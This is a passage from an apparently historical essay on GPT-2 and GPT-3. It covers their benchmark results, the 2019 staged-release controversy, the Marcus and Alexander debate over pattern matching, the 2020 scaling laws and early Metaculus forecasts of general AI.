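Guessing scores about 50% on Winograd schemas, the questions about what "it" means. The test had only 273 questions, so the seven-point improvement amounted to about 19 more correct answers.

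The weaker results are more relevant to general ability, because nobody had designed GPT-2 for those tasks. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, so they were surprised that it could translate at all. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after the article. The score fell by 6.4 points without this prompt, so GPT-2 had learned what usually follows it. But the summaries often confused details such as how many cars had crashed, and they scored far worse than simply copying an article's first three sentences, which scored 31.6.

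GPT-2's answers to factual questions were similarly mixed. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but gave California as the largest US state and Montana as the state on Montana's western border. It was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it assigned its answers the highest probability. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, though he credited himself with 17.

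He and his colleagues judged the zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice. They were more excited about the effect of size. Of the four versions they had trained, the largest answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, which had 117 million weights. None of the four had learned all it could from its training text, so more training would have helped too. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) therefore predicted further improvement with more computing power and data, but gave no numbers.

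Copying from the training text can't easily explain the results. Radford and colleagues searched that text for runs of eight words from the tests and found an average overlap of 3.2%, less than the overlap between the tests and their official training sets. When they dropped every overlapping LAMBADA question, the score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a check on GPT-2's writing, which shared fewer phrases with the training text than human-written test passages did. These checks rule out much word-for-word copying, but they can't detect paraphrases.

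### The quarrel over the release

Much of the public argument about GPT-2 in 2019 was about its possible misuse rather than human-level AI. On 14 February, OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and the full model on 5 November, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*.

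Critics objected that OpenAI had encouraged excitement about GPT-2 and then prevented anyone from checking whether it was justified. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers he knew of had, according to The Next Web. VentureBeat counted François Chollet among the critics and noted that outsiders could not fully verify the results. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that access to powerful AI is not always good.

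Whether GPT-2 was dangerous is a separate question from whether it was progress towards human-level AI, since a program can flood the internet with spam without understanding any of it. The delay mattered for the second question mainly because most outsiders could not test the largest version until November. For nine months they had to judge it largely from OpenAI's scores and from samples OpenAI had chosen by hand.

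### A bigger version of a known method

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the reaction to GPT-2 in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He wrote that OpenAI had trained a language model on a large dataset and shown that it helped with tasks with little training data, after which "the world promptly lost its mind".

OpenAI itself called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of its 2018 model, GPT, with over ten times as many weights and as much data. Lipton's description of the method as familiar is a good reason not to credit OpenAI with a new idea, but a weak reason to dismiss the result as evidence about the future. Buying more chips and collecting more text is easier to plan than having a new idea. If size alone had produced the improvement, others could expect to repeat it.

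KDnuggets' article said it was easier after GPT-2 than before to call it obvious that more data and computing power give better models. Its writer doubted that a colleague would have believed, a week earlier, that a program had written OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about the discovery of talking unicorns.

Scott Alexander argued for taking GPT-2 seriously in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", a February 2019 post that the SSC Podcast (2019) also released as audio. He was responding to a machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. Alexander was impressed that GPT-2 had developed skills such as translation without being trained for them.

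Alexander replied that people do much the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some words, and a still more careful one restructures the sentence. The most careful changes everything except the underlying idea, which people no longer call plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 did this less well than people because it was less powerful, not because it was doing something different.

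His comparison shows why "pattern matching" is a poor objection by itself, since the term covers everything from copying to understanding. But he did not show that more computing power would take a program from copying to understanding. He had argued in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) that the brain also works largely by prediction, though he admitted it would be an exaggeration to say it does nothing else. Like Demis Hassabis's argument about reinforcement learning, his argument leaves open what else intelligence requires.

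Alexander later described GPT-2 as a general pattern-recognition program that could take on any problem that could be written as text. To test this, he asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether it could learn chess from written records of games. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a version running within a week. In Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), Alexander, a weak player, reports that he beat it but lost a rook. His clumsy opening resembled a standard one, so the program played the standard reply, which in this position put its queen where he could take it.

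Presser had trained GPT-2 further on chess games, so it had not picked up chess by itself. The experiment, like AlphaZero, shows that one design could learn different things, but it doesn't show that a single trained network could do them all. Alexander wrote that he still didn't know how impressed to be.

### Marcus's trophies and cookies

Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018 and later found several of them in GPT-2. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), he treated the model as a test of two ideas. One was the philosopher John Locke's view that people learn nearly everything from experience, whereas Marcus thinks they are born with ways of representing things such as objects, space and time. The other was Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 forecast that "thought vectors" would give computers common sense.

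Marcus began with what GPT-2 did well. It wrote fluently, usually stayed on the subject, coped with typing errors and sometimes answered factual questions. When he wrote that he had grown up in Athens and spoke fluent, it continued with "Greek". Then he gave it the beginnings of other short passages:

| What Marcus wrote | How GPT-2 continued |
|---|---|
| He puts two trophies on a table and adds another, so the total is | Five trophies |
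| He has four plates and puts one cookie on each, so the total is | 24 cookies |
| He grew up in Mykonos and speaks fluent | Creole |
| He grew up in Cleveland and speaks fluent | Spanish |
| Everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives there, therefore | Peter hadn't known that Susan was a ghost |
| A is bigger than B, and B is bigger than C, therefore A is bigger than | B |

On a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019, GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time. He concluded that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about and that researchers should invest in different approaches. Yann LeCun had attributed GPT-2's counting errors to a peculiarity of numbers, but Marcus found the same problem with animals, objects and places.

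Some of Marcus's examples are weaker than others. Someone from Cleveland who mentions speaking a language fluently may well mean Spanish, because few Americans would mention English. "A is bigger than B" is true, though it isn't the conclusion Marcus wanted. GPT-2 was continuing a text, not answering a question, and a ghost story is one way to continue a passage about Susan. It also picks tokens partly at random, so its answers would vary between runs even if it gave the right one a high probability. Marcus's test therefore didn't separate what GPT-2 had learned from whether the prompt brought it out. The TL;DR experiment had shown how much difference a prompt could make.

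GPT-2's answers about the trophies and the cookies, though, were wrong on any reading of the prompts. Marcus was right that GPT-2 could not reliably keep track of even three objects, and its fluent sentences made that easy to miss. The Economist had published an "interview" with GPT-2 the month before, leaving out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed. OpenAI itself had said that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample.

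Marcus also disputed Ilya Sutskever's claim to The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have "the equivalent of understanding". He argued that prediction is only one part of comprehension. His example was Shakespeare's audience, who probably did not expect the poet to compare someone to a summer's day but understood him when he did.

That example shows that people can understand a sentence without predicting it. Sutskever had made a different claim, that nobody could predict *perfectly* without understanding. The trophies partly support his claim, because a program can only predict the right total every time if it can count. But nobody can build a perfect predictor, so his claim could not show how much a merely good one would understand.

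### How later models did, and Marcus's reply

GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, appeared four months after Marcus's article. OpenAI's researchers gave it addition problems with a few worked examples in the prompt, and it got 100% of the two-digit sums and about 80% of the three-digit sums right. They searched its training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so it had not simply memorized the answers. The next-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

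In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published new prompts that GPT-3 failed. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In June 2022 Alexander went back to the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and found that GPT-3 handled most of them. He predicted that larger models would likewise handle the prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

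Marcus replied that success on published examples proves little, because companies may have trained later models on them. He added that the same kinds of errors kept appearing elsewhere. In 2025 he pointed out that chatbots could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. He takes this as a sign that they lack a reliable internal model of the board and of the world.

The first part of his reply is reasonable for any single prompt, but it can't explain the overall improvement, since current models count trophies and cookies correctly in wordings that nobody has published. The evidence since 2020 goes against his view that a text predictor couldn't learn such things without a different approach. His complaint about reliability has lasted longer, but it has changed from a list of things that models cannot do into a claim that they will always fail somewhere, which is much harder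 to test.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

The same month that Marcus recommended different approaches, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They had trained many networks, the smallest with under a thousand weights and the largest about the size of GPT-2, and measured each one's loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better prediction. When they made the best use of the available computing power C, the loss followed a power law:

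L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant.

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from about 5% to 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). Those 20 doublings would take under six years at the pace OpenAI had reported in 2018, and almost nine years at the 5.2-month doubling time measured since 2020.

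This return looks poor, but it was predictable. Similar laws held for the number of weights and the amount of data, and details such as the number of layers made little difference within wide limits. Researchers at Baidu had found comparable curves in 2017. A laboratory could now estimate from small, cheap experiments how well a very expensive network would predict text.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their laws must break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing power, give or take a factor of ten, because the law for computing power would then predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They speculated that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. GPT-4 used about 25 times that much computing power and was still better than its predecessors. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little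 data for large networks. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan's team had advised making the network 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer, while DeepMind found that both should grow by about 3.2 times.

The larger problem for forecasting human-level AI is that the law doesn't predict the loss at which a network can add two-digit numbers, let alone do a job. The ability to add appeared quite suddenly between 13 and 175 billion weights, while the loss fell smoothly. Someone who trusted the law completely in January 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well, but not its abilities.

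OpenAI's vaguer forecast of February 2019, that performance on the other tasks would improve too, came true quickly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 29.9% of the factual questions correctly and scored 39.2 on French-to-English translation, compared with 4.1% and 11.5 for GPT-2. On questions about a document, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples, up from GPT-2's 55. The translation result overstates the effect of size, because OpenAI had filtered French out of GPT-2's training text but not GPT-3's.

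### Forecasts in the last months before GPT-3

Outside OpenAI, GPT-2 had no visible effect on expected dates. Researchers surveyed in late 2019, more than half a year after the announcement, gave a 50% date of 2060, almost the same as in 2016. At OpenAI, where staff could see the scaling results before anyone else, about half reportedly expected AGI within 15 years. This early access may explain some of the difference, along with who chose to work there.

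Members of the public could join in from January 2020, when the forecasting site Metaculus asked when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system would have to do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
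- learn to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of under 100 hours of play

This milestone is much easier than the surveys' "every task". It doesn't require a system to do physical work or practise a profession, and a laboratory could meet it with a system that was useless for most jobs, so its date can't be compared directly with the surveys' dates.

Metaculus added a stricter question about general AI in August 2020, after GPT-3 became public. Charts of that forecast have no values from before GPT-3, so they can't show how much GPT-3 changed the forecast. Metaculus's easier question had been open for only about four months when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.
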